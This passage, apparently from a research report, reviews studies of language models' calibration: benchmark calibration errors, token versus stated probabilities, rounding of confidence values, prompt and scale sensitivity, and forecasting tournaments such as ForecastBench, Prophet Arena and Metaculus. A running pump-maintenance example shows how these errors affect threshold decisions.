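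A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question had a Brier score of 0.105 (lower is better), about the same as the two best models. But the Brier score also depends on how many answers are right. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% right, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time, and its actual score was 0.040 lower. The volunteer got 70.5% right and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. The volunteer's actual score was 0.103 lower, so the volunteer's confidence carried more information than Gemini's about which answers were right.

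Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on 102 easy questions about charts and tables:

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.1% | 97.9% | +0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 97.1% | 89.3% | −7.8 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 96.1% | 89.9% | −6.2 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 95.1% | 93.6% | −1.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 94.1% | 88.7% | −5.4 |
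| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.3% | 97.8% | +13.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost perfectly calibrated here. On a harder set that required finding and combining facts from a folder of financial documents, it still stated about 98% confidence but was right only about 82% of the time. That set had 41 questions, which each model answered three times, and an audit found that some of the paper's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. Even so, a model that nearly always states 98% will look calibrated on any test where it gets 98% right.

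Models' stated confidence is also far from their accuracy on *Humanity's Last Exam*, a larger set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Scale AI uses each model's stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error, which is like the ECE but gives large gaps more weight. A table in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, credited to Scale AI and dated February 2026, lists errors of 46 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 50 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the two models that did best on ConfidenceBench. Gemini answered 45.9% of the questions correctly, so if it had stated the same confidence every time, an error of 50 points would put that confidence at about 96%.

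Part of that error may come from the test. Suppose a model is 90% confident in each of 100 answers, and 90 are right. A test made from the ten questions it got wrong and ten it got right would show 50% accuracy at 90% confidence, although the model was calibrated on the full set. Any test that favors questions models find hard can have this effect. Errors in the answer key also make models look overconfident. The research organization FutureHouse estimated that around 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong.

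Results on mathematical proofs fall between these extremes. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models filled gaps in proofs and rated their confidence. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 had an ECE of 0.12, Claude Opus 4.5 had 0.13, and the other models did worse. For a scaffold that acts only on very confident answers, the error in the top confidence band matters more than the average error. The top-band error was 0.008 for GPT-5.2, 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.12 for Gemini 3.1, so the three models would differ a great deal in such a scaffold despite having nearly the same ECE.

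Developers' own reports describe the problem in other ways. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 mentions "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Counts of correct and incorrect answers show how often a model is wrong when it answers, but not whether the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

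### A few round numbers

Models use very few of the numbers available to them when they state their confidence. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B used only eight confidence values (60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98%) when it labeled film-review sentences from the standard SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. More than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's numbers clustered in a similar way. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which over 98% of the numbers that Gemma 4 31B stated on one set of exam questions were exactly 100.

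Because the stated confidence takes only eight values, many decision thresholds select the same sentences. A scaffold that acts when confidence is above 90% selects the same sentences as one that acts above 94%, namely those at 95% and 98%. Yet a 90% threshold suits a decision in which a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative, while a 94% threshold suits one in which it is almost 16 times as bad. With a 99% threshold, the scaffold would never act.

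Merdjanovska and colleagues show how tied confidence scores affect a user who can leave uncertain sentences unlabeled. Leaving out the 23.6% of sentences with the lowest stated confidence gives 97.9% accuracy on the rest. To reach 98%, the user has to leave out 39.7%, because sentences with the same stated confidence must be kept or dropped together.

Their remedy uses the probabilities behind the digits. When a model writes "95", it has computed a probability for every digit that could have come first and for every digit that could have come second. The method replaces the written number with

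Σ 10d × P(first digit = d) + Σ d × P(second digit = d)

where d runs from 0 to 9 in both sums. Suppose the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 8 with probability 0.2, and the second is 5 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. The result is 88 + 4.5 = 92.5. Another sentence that also got a written "95" might come out at 94.1, which lets the code rank the two.

The formula is an approximation because the second digit can depend on the first. If a model is equally likely to write 95 or 80, its average answer is 87.5. But if it writes the 9, the code uses only the second-digit probabilities that follow a 9 and calculates 85 + 5 = 90.

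On the film reviews, the method increased the number of distinct confidence values from eight to 630, and the user could reach 98% accuracy by leaving out 28.1% of the sentences. Averaged over four datasets, however, ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234 and AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The finer values give more choice of cut-off but are just as overconfident. The method also needs token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

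Coarse confidence scores can also distort comparisons between methods. A common test plots accuracy against the share of cases left out and measures the area under the curve. If the analyst joins the few available points with straight lines, the area includes cut-offs that no user could choose. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five methods on Qwen3-32B. The frequency of an answer over four samples ranked best when they used straight lines, but worst when they used a stepped curve, which counts only the real cut-offs.

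Rounding causes limited damage in a decision like the pump owner's. If a model had good probabilities and rounded them to the nearest 5%, no error would exceed 2.5 points, and the regret per pump would be at most 2.5. The larger problem arises when a model gives the same number, such as 95%, to cases with very different chances of being right.

### Stated probability against token probability

Whether token probabilities are better than stated ones depends partly on where the experimenter reads them. Kim and Kang also compared the two in their experiment with fixed answers and changing prompts, across 20 settings (five models on four question-answering datasets).

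| Score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The stated probabilities are 43 points off on average, which is far too much for most decisions. But they rank the answers fairly well. They do this better than token probabilities read after the bare question, but worse than token probabilities read after the prompt that produced the answers. In eight of the 20 settings, this reversal was too large for chance to explain easily.

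The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but those taken after the bare question are mostly too low, while those taken after the original prompt are always too high on average. Which one is better calibrated therefore depends on how often the model is right. A general claim that token probabilities are better or worse than stated ones is of little use without the prompt and the accuracy. These were mostly small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, that answered without reasoning first, although the shift also appeared in models of up to 72 billion.

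Kim and Kang then supplied the answers and asked the models only for their confidence in them. On average, the models gave a correct answer 5.6 points more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. They rated the two answers equally in 46% of the pairs and rated the wrong answer higher in 22%. On a trivia dataset that lists several accepted forms of each answer, replacing the first listed form with the standard one raised the confidence by 11.4 points, though both were correct. How familiar an answer looks may therefore affect the stated confidence more than whether it is true.

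### Why stated confidence is too high

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the source of inflated confidence inside two three-billion-parameter models. They took questions that a model had answered wrongly but confidently, replaced its wrong answer in the prompt with the correct one, and asked again how confident it was. In the cases they chose for analysis, the model was much less confident in the correct answer than it had been in its own wrong one.

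The researchers compared the models' internal computations with each of the two answers in place to trace which parts of the network pushed the stated confidence up. A small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the effect. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, cut the models' internal bias toward high numbers over low ones by 74 to 79%. Largely the same components were involved across three question sets, which suggests that the inflation is a stable feature of each model rather than a reaction to particular questions.

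Zhao and colleagues then reduced the inflation by shifting the activity of ten components while the model stated its confidence. On questions about little-known facts, this lowered the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B from 0.570 to 0.063. A stronger shift lowered it to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. Since the answers were the same in both cases, the stronger shift probably made the model's confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. If this effect went far enough, the model would state the same confidence for every answer, like the forecaster who states 15% for every pump.

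Kumaran proposes that a model's stated confidence measures something other than its chance of being right. In the experiments, a model answered a question and stated its confidence without being told what would follow. Later it was shown its answer again and chose between giving it to a user and saying "I don't know". Across eight models, the stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC.

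The gap alone doesn't prove much. If a model answers whenever its confidence is at least 70%, its confidence will predict the choice perfectly, however well or badly it estimates correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the stated confidence that token probabilities could account for and tested the remainder. In the models that answered without reasoning, the remainder still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49, about the same as guessing). The argument assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about whether its answer is correct. That is plausible for those models but less so for models that reason first, where stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probability did in four of seven comparisons.

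If Kumaran is right, using the number in an expected-utility calculation could count the harm of a mistake twice. Readiness to give an answer can reflect how bad a mistake would be as well as how likely it is, and the scaffold already multiplies by how bad it would be.

### Confidence in an answer and the probability of an event

For a yes-or-no question, confidence in an answer converts directly into the probability of an event. If a model predicts with 95% confidence that a pump won't fail, the implied probability of failure is 5%. Overconfidence in this answer means underestimating the risk. Suppose the model makes this prediction for each of 100 pumps and 15 fail. The scaffold protects none of them, because 5% is below the 10% threshold, and the regret is 5 per pump. If the model instead predicts that the pumps will fail, the same overconfidence exaggerates the risk and leads to unnecessary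 precautions.

With more than two outcomes, confidence in one answer doesn't determine the probabilities of the others. If a model answers "leak" with 50% confidence, the other 50% could be split in any way between normal operation and a burst, and most of the expected loss may depend on that split. Free-text answers are worse because the confidence may not be about an outcome at all. A model might estimate that 6% of such pumps fail each year and be 90% confident in that figure. The expected-utility calculation should use 6% as the probability of failure, and a scaffold that used 90% instead would be badly wrong.

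The two quantities also improve in different ways. A model can become better calibrated on questions with known answers by learning more of the answers, since a model that is right 98% of the time can state 98% for everything. But a model can't learn in advance whether a pump will fail. If the best available information leaves a 15% chance of failure, it has to learn to answer 15%. High accuracy on exam questions, and the low calibration error that can come with it, is therefore weak evidence that a model can estimate such probabilities. These tests provide more useful evidence of faults in how models produce numbers, such as the habit of writing 95%, and those faults could plausibly carry over to predictions about events.

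A closer test gives the model a description of a case and scores its probability for an outcome that the description doesn't settle. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024) does this with records for about 3.2 million people from the American Community Survey, a US Census survey. Software turns some of a person's survey answers into a short text and asks the model about another answer from the same record. For example, a prompt might give someone's age, education and occupation and ask whether their income is above a certain level. People who fit the description have different incomes, so the model should give a probability between 0 and 1 that matches the share of them above that level, which can be calculated from the survey.

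Most of the scores in this study were token probabilities of multiple-choice answers. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, gave probabilities too close to even odds, while instruction-tuned models, which developers train further to follow instructions, gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1. Instruction tuning generally worsened the calibration of multiple-choice answers but improved it when the model stated a number. Scaffolds mostly ask instruction-tuned models for a number, which is the case where the tuning generally helped. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, and a better-calibrated number may still be too inaccurate for a particular decision.

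The base models' error would lead the pump owner to take needless precautions on safe pumps. It would do no harm for a pump with a true risk of 40%, since a probability pulled toward 50% stays above the threshold. But an overconfident estimate of 5% for the same pump would cost the owner 30.

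## Forecasts scored against later events

The test closest to how a scaffold would use a probability is to ask the model about an event that hasn't happened yet and wait for the outcome. The uncertainty is then about the world rather than about what the model learned in training. The model also can't have read the answer already, which is partly why Metaculus (2026), a platform where people forecast public events, scores language models on open questions. People can forecast the same questions, which gives a standard of comparison.

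### Testing on past events

Waiting for events to resolve takes time, so many researchers run backtests, which ask the model about events that happened after its training data ends but whose outcomes are already known. A backtest is reliable only to the extent that the model has no access to those outcomes.

A model's training data can include the outcomes it is asked to forecast. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nel (2025) tested five models on 300 questions from Kalshi, a US exchange where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. Nel used only questions that closed after October 1, 2025, to keep the outcomes out of the training data. But two of the models have a listed knowledge cutoff of October 2025, so they could have seen some of that month's outcomes.

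Search results are another source of leaks. A newspaper may update an article after the event but keep the original date, so a date filter can miss articles that reveal the outcome. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested 12 models for this effect. Lu collected news afterwards for 334 Metaculus questions and filtered it by date, then compared the results with those for another 130 questions, whose news was collected on the day each question opened. OpenAI's o3 had a Brier score of 0.1352 on the first set and 0.1375 on the second, so there is no sign of a large leak. But the two sets contain different questions, and the standard errors are about 0.010 and 0.016, so a leak that improved the score by 0.03 could easily have gone unnoticed.

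The choice of questions can also bias a backtest, even if nothing leaks. Suppose someone asks in January whether each of 100 pumps will fail by the end of the year, and each has a 12% chance of failing. By the end of March about three have failed, which settles those questions and leaves the other 97 open. If a researcher builds a test from only the settled questions, every pump in it failed, and a correct forecast of 12% looks far too low. The researcher can avoid this bias by choosing questions by their deadline and waiting until all of them are settled. Any set limited to events that resolved within a short window, as Nel's was (46 days), could have a milder form of this bias if some of its questions had later deadlines.

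### ForecastBench

ForecastBench avoids these problems by drawing on about 1,000 automatically updated questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs it, also compares models with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

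In the first published results, from 2024, expert forecasters did significantly better than the best language models. Lu cites a Brier score of 0.121 from ForecastBench as a baseline for a human crowd. That is lower than o3's 0.1352, but the questions were different, and easier questions lower everyone's score.

By July 2026 the gap had closed or nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, explains that "parity" means the models and superforecasters are statistically indistinguishable. Reaching parity in this sense is a large change in two years, but it doesn't establish equality, because a real difference can be too small to detect with the available questions.

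### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena, the benchmark in Yang, Mahns and colleagues' *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), also measures the monetary value of forecasts. It covers 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before October 11, 2025. Each event contains one or more yes-or-no markets, such as one for every team that could win the NBA championship, for a total of 72,136 markets. About three quarters of the events are sporting events.

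A search program collects news about each event. Every model receives the same news and current Kalshi prices, then states a probability for each market. The models forecast each event several times, with each new forecast made halfway between the previous one and the market's close. Yang and colleagues leave out forecasts from the last three hours, when accuracy may depend more on having the latest news than on reasoning well.

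To measure the return, the researchers simulate a bet of $1 on every market. If a "Yes" contract costs q, a "No" contract costs about 1 − q, and the rule is to buy "Yes" if the model's probability is at least q and "No" otherwise. An average return of 1 means breaking even. The paper highlights five of the 23 models and model settings it tested, along with a baseline that simply repeats the market's probability:

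| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE | Average return per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

All five models have a lower ECE than the market, though Gemini 2.5 Flash's is lower by only 0.002. GPT-5 also has a slightly better Brier score than the market, but the difference is well within the margin of error. The models could see the market's probability before they answered, so a model that copied it would have matched the market's Brier score of 0.187. On average, the models did best when given both news and prices and worst when given neither. A pump owner has no market price to show the model, so they would have to expect worse scores than those in the table.

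None of the five models broke even, although their probabilities were nearly as accurate as the market's or slightly more so. This is because a model's return depends on which side of the market price its forecast falls, while the Brier score measures how far the forecast is from the outcome. Yang and colleagues give the example of an event with a true probability of 60% and a "Yes" contract that costs 50 cents. A forecaster who says 45% has a better expected Brier score than one who says 90% (0.2625 against 0.33), but buys "No" and gets back an average of 80 cents per dollar. The forecaster who says 90% buys "Yes" and gets back an average of $1.20.

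A forecast that is nearly right can lose money too. If the true probability is 60%, the price is 58 cents and the forecaster says 57%, the error is only three points, but the forecaster buys "No" and gets back about 95 cents per dollar on average. Forecasts close to the price will often have this problem. This is at least part of the reason the models rank differently in different columns of the table. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a worse Brier score than Grok 4 but a better return, although the returns are noisy enough that this could be chance.

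Users who want to avoid large losses have a further reason not to rely on the Brier score. In another of the paper's examples, a forecaster states only 0% or 100% and is occasionally wrong. With one error in every 100 forecasts, its Brier score is an excellent 0.01, but someone who believes the forecasts will bet everything each time and be ruined by the first error. A second forecaster says 67% three quarters of the time and 0% otherwise, and is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier score is much worse, at 0.167, but someone who believes the 67% forecasts will hold some money back. If the user's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, which makes ruin infinitely bad, the second forecaster's probabilities are more useful.

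How a model does at the ends of the scale therefore matters a great deal. The best-calibrated model in Prophet Arena was o3. In the middle of the scale its calibration was similar to that of the worst model, but it did much better below 10% and above 90%, where its forecasts almost always pointed to the right outcome. The models made many such forecasts, and Yang and colleagues think this helps to explain the gap in both Brier score and return. With a threshold of 10%, every forecast in the lowest band tells the pump owner to hold off, so a model that is reliable there misses few failures. (A ten-point band can't show whether a forecast of 1% should have been 0.1%.)

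Several leading models also had better Brier scores than the market when the event was far off, but the market overtook them as the event approached because traders took in late news faster. This is mildly encouraging for decisions like the pump owner's, which people have to make well in advance.

### Which probabilities are wrong

A scaffold's developer can't tell from an average error which decisions it will affect. Lu's calibration curves show that the models were mostly overconfident when they gave high probabilities and reasonably well calibrated when they gave probabilities below 10%. GPT-4.1 was close to perfectly calibrated up to about 70%, but events to which it gave higher probabilities happened much less often than predicted. Its probabilities could have been fairly useful to the pump owner but a poor basis for any decision with a threshold of 80%.

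Lu found the opposite error when the models were asked to write a script instead of a direct forecast. In the script, set on the day the question resolved, two famous forecasters discuss the result. The two Claude Sonnet models then gave about 50% to events that happened about 80% of the time. The script prompt also made most models less accurate overall, and o3's Brier score rose from 0.1352 to 0.1985. The direction of a model's error can therefore change with the prompt, so a developer can't measure it once and correct for it.

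Nel's results are more recent and give the figures for each band. For Claude Opus 4.5, they come to:

| Stated probability of "yes" | Questions | Average stated | Share that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Opus was overconfident at the top of the scale, as Lu found GPT-4.1 to be, but unlike GPT-4.1 it also gave probabilities that were too low at the bottom. It gave 36 events a probability below 10%, with an average of 5%, and seven of them happened. If those forecasts had been calibrated and the events were independent, the chance of seven or more happening would have been less than 1%. If the events had been pump failures, with the costs used so far, the scaffold would have left all 36 pumps unprotected and the owner would have lost 700, while protecting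 all of them would have cost 360.

This doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 is a worse forecaster than o3, because Nel gave the models only the question and its rules, while the models in Prophet Arena also had news and market prices. A forecaster who knows little about an event should state a probability closer to the base rate, and Opus 4.5's probabilities weren't close enough.

Nel's worst result probably comes from misreading the model's stated confidence. GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, had an ECE of 0.395, from which Nel concludes that reasoning harms calibration. The prompt asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for the model's confidence that the answer is "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a figure of 50% or more in 299 of 300 cases. Only about 40% of the events happened, so if it had expected nearly all of them, its yes-or-no answers would have been right about 40% of the time. They were right 65% of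 the time, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in that "no".

If we read the figures this way, GPT-5.2 was right about 72% of the time when it stated more than 90%. That is still overconfident, but the gap between it and Opus 4.5, which was right 79% of the time at the same level, is smaller than we would expect from their ECEs. DeepSeek-V3.2's figures are also mostly in the upper half of the scale, so the same confusion may affect them. A scaffold that made this mistake would treat a model that is 95% sure a pump won't fail as if it had predicted a 95% chance of failure.

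The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier. The main comparisons from 2026 rank forecasters by overall score, which can improve while the highest and lowest stated probabilities remain unreliable.

### Tournaments against people

Lu's paper compares the experts' median Brier score over the questions, 0.0225, with o3's average, 0.1352, and concludes that experts still beat language models by a wide margin. Most questions turn out as a good forecaster expects, so the median does not reflect the few large misses. A forecaster who gives every event a 15% chance would also have a median of 0.0225 if about a fifth of the events happened. The experts' average score was 0.1573, slightly worse than o3's, although they answered only some of the questions.

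Metaculus runs a more careful comparison in tournaments that match forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters selected for their records. Each team's forecast for a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for what happened to the professional team's, so it compares their log loss. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

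In the second quarter of 2025, the top ten bots scored −20.03 against the professionals. On a yes-or-no question, that means giving the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, for example 49% instead of 60%. Metaculus reports that the bots scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a score of −0.26 for the following season, a difference too small to show which team was better. In February, Metaculus had projected that AI would overtake the professionals by mid-2027.

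Bots can tie with professionals on this measure and still make errors that change decisions. Suppose every question had a true probability of 6%, the professionals said 6%, and the bots said 15%. The bots would lose about 4 points per question on average, which is within the confidence interval for spring. In the pump example, the same error made the scaffold buy the wrong precaution.

Individual professionals still had an edge over individual bots. In spring, nine of the ten finished above every bot. In summer, four did.

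AIs have also placed near the top of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting competition open to anyone. In spring 2026, people took the top two places and an AI built by the company Preseen came third. The Hindustan Times reported that an AI won the summer Cup on September 5, the first AI to do so, and that other AIs came second and fifth. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, reproduces a leaderboard from August 20 that is consistent with this, showing a bot called laertes in first place with 661 points, ahead of a person with 621. However, each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* warns that luck strongly affects the results of any such contest.

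The Hindustan Times also reports profits in real markets. The company FutureSearch has gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The first result covers only a few months. The second was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and the best returns among very many traders will look extraordinary even if luck explains much of them.

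### A winning system and a single answer

The entrants that match professionals are systems in which a language model is only one part. GreeneiBot2, the winner of Metaculus's spring tournament, runs several kinds of research in parallel and combines the results of repeated forecasts. Metaculus's *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey* concludes that, when everyone has access to the leading models, the code around them makes a much larger difference.

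Metaculus also enters simpler bots of its own, which are closer to a typical scaffold. Each one gives a model the question, a summary of recent news, and the same prompt. The prompt instructs the model to consider how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and how each outcome could come about, and then to state a probability. Bots of this type came first in early 2025 and second in the following quarter. In spring 2026, for the first time, none reached the top ten, and only one, which used GPT-5.1, reached the top 20.

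The bots' rankings in the Cup depend on which people they are compared with. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only a few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bot also placed 33rd, which is below the middle. Similar bots using Gemini 2.5 Pro had placed 37th of 51 and 23rd of 42 in the two earlier Cups.

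A scaffold that asks for a probability without supplying any news resembles the winners even less. Nel's test is the closest match to that setup, since the models had to answer from the question alone. Forecasting 40% every time, the share of events that happened, would have produced a Brier score of 0.24. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227. The other four models scored between 0.339 and 0.433, although misread figures probably account for part of that.

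## Experiments that change the wording, the scale or the context

Researchers can't score a forecast until they know the outcome, which may take a year. But they can find some errors sooner by keeping the evidence about the event fixed, changing something that shouldn't matter (such as the phrasing of the question), and measuring how far the model's stated probability moves.

Suppose a model states 7% when the scaffold asks for "the probability that the pump fails" and 12% when it asks "how likely the pump is to fail". The pump is the same, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. If the scaffold buys a precaution whenever the stated probability is above 10%, it buys one after the second question but not after the first. Unless the true probability is exactly 10%, one of those choices is worse than the other, but the experiment doesn't show which.

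Like any other error in a stated probability, a shift changes the action only if it moves the probability across the decision threshold, so the average shift is a poor predictor of whether a particular decision will change.

Staying put is no proof of quality either. A model that states 15% for every pump in every wording passes these tests perfectly.

### Seven ways to ask for confidence

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, had models answer factual questions and then asked for their confidence with seven prompts. Three prompts asked for a probability, each on a different scale (0 to 1, 0% to 100%, or 0 to 10). Two replaced the word "probability" with "confidence" or "certainty". The last two had the model choose one of 13 phrases, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain", either from a plain list or from lettered options. The researchers converted every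 answer to a number between 0 and 1.

They measured robustness, which is 1 minus the standard deviation of a question's confidence scores across the prompts, averaged over the questions. The result was 0.913, so the standard deviation averaged 8.7 percentage points. A set of numbers can't have a standard deviation greater than half its range, so the highest and lowest of the seven scores must have been at least 17 points apart on average. With a spread of that size around a risk of 10%, the pump owner's choice would depend on which prompt was used.

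Part of the spread may come from a mistake in one prompt. The paper describes the "certainty" prompt as using a scale from 0 to 1, but the printed prompt gives a scale from 0 to 10. If the models received the printed version, a reply of "1" could have meant either full certainty or very little.

Rewording the request for the answer had much less effect. Xia and colleagues tried ten versions, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer for the question", and compared the confidence scores when the answers meant the same thing. Robustness was 0.986, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 points. They suggest this is because the text that precedes the stated confidence is then almost the same. Kim and Kang found that token probabilities can be far more sensitive to earlier text.

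However, stated confidence can jump on individual questions even when the average variation is small. In one published case, a 123-billion-parameter Mistral model gave equivalent answers to a question about the element with the symbol Ti under all ten versions, but stated a confidence of 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. If confidence varied this way on 2.8% of questions and stayed constant on the rest, the average standard deviation would be 1.4 points. For a user making a single important decision, the risk of such a jump matters more than the average.

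Stated confidence was also stable but badly calibrated on PopQA, one of the four question sets, with a robustness of 0.98 and an ECE of 0.61.

Larger models were more consistent across the seven prompts, and models with up to 32 billion parameters had particular trouble with the lettered phrases. Most of the 11 models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are several generations old, so the 17-point gap may overstate the problem in current models.

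### Why a high correlation is not enough

In *Look It Up*, Kale (2026) tested two newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 factual questions using two prompts. Kale asked the models to rate their confidence in the answer in one prompt and to accompany the answer with a confidence score in the other, both times between 0 and 1. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.88, depending on the model and whether it could search the web. Kale concludes that the scores are reasonably stable.

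For a ranking they are, but a correlation doesn't show whether the level has changed. The formula subtracts each set's own average and divides by its own standard deviation, so adding five points to every score leaves the correlation as it was. Here are five pumps with a correlation of exactly 1:

| Pump | First wording | Second wording | Choice at a 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 7% | holds both times |
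| B | 4% | 9% | holds both times |
| C | 6% | 11% | changes |
| D | 8% | 13% | changes |
| E | 12% | 17% | buys both times |

Even without a change in level, a correlation of 0.85 leaves room for many different choices. If both sets of scores have the same average and the same standard deviation σ, the differences between them have a standard deviation of

σ × √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation. With σ at 20 points and r at 0.85, that is 11 points, more than the whole distance from the pump owner's threshold to zero.

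Kale also compared the models' calibration with web search turned off and on. The questions were about facts from before the models' training cutoffs, so search wasn't strictly necessary. With search on, the models got more answers right, but the ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for GPT-5 and from 0.08 to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Overconfidence caused by search, which is Kale's explanation, can't fully account for these results. Claude got 86.8% of the answers right with search on. If it had stated 100% every time, which is as overconfident as a model can be, its ECE and Brier score would both have been 0.132. The reported Brier score is 0.41. Wrong answers can account for at most 0.132 of that, so at least 0.278 must come from correct answers with low stated confidence, unless the reported score is wrong. A developer who turns on search therefore has reason to measure calibration again, but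 can't reliably predict which way it will have changed.

### The response scale

A model's tendency to give round numbers depends partly on the scale in the prompt. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) varied only the scale, using integer scales from 0 to 5, 10, 50 or 100 and shifted scales such as 20 to 100 and 40 to 100. The bottom of each scale meant "no confidence at all" and the top meant absolute certainty. On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the answers of GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick clustered strongly on round numbers. Coarser and shifted scales changed this pattern.

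If a model prefers certain numerals, shifting the scale can change the probability its answer implies. Suppose a model tends to write 70 when it is fairly sure. On a scale from 0 to 100, this is 70%. On a scale from 20 to 100, it is 50 steps out of 80, or 62.5%, and on a scale from 40 to 100, it is 30 out of 60, or 50%. A scaffold with a threshold of 60% would act on the first two answers but not the third. If the written number instead reflected a finely graded quantity inside the model, shifting the scale would only stretch or squeeze the distribution of answers.

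Coarse scales also force even a perfect forecaster to round. If the true risk for a pump is 6%, the closest answers are:

| Scale | Smallest risk above zero | Closest answer to 6% | Scaffold's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 20% | 0, meaning 0% | holds |
| 0 to 10 | 10% | 1, meaning 10% | buys, wrongly |
| 0 to 50 | 2% | 3, meaning 6% | holds |
| 0 to 100 | 1% | 6, meaning 6% | holds |

The coarsest scale, from 0 to 5, does better here than the scale from 0 to 10, because the forecaster switches from 0 to 1 at a risk of 10%, which happens to be the owner's threshold. On the scale from 0 to 10, the forecaster switches at 5%, so the scaffold protects every pump with a risk above 5%. A scale works well for a single decision if one of its switching points lies close to the threshold, and a fine scale makes that likely for any threshold. But even the scale from 0 to 100 has no value between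 zero and 1%, so it is useless for rare disasters.

### Phrases turned into numbers

Scaffolds that ask for a phrase need a dictionary, and the choice of dictionary can decide the action. Xia and colleagues took theirs from a 2023 manuscript by Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider on how people perceive probability words:

| Phrase | Number | Phrase | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 2% | Better than even | 60% |
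| Highly unlikely | 5% | Likely, probably | 70% |
| Chances are slight, little chance | 10% | Very good chance | 80% |
| Unlikely | 20% | Highly likely | 90% |
| Probably not | 25% | Almost certain | 95% |
| About even | 50% | | |

If a model calls a pump "highly unlikely" to fail, this dictionary converts the phrase to a 5% probability, and the scaffold doesn't buy the precaution. Under DeLLMa's dictionary, the lowest risk a factor with two possible values could have was about 14%, so the scaffold always bought the precaution.

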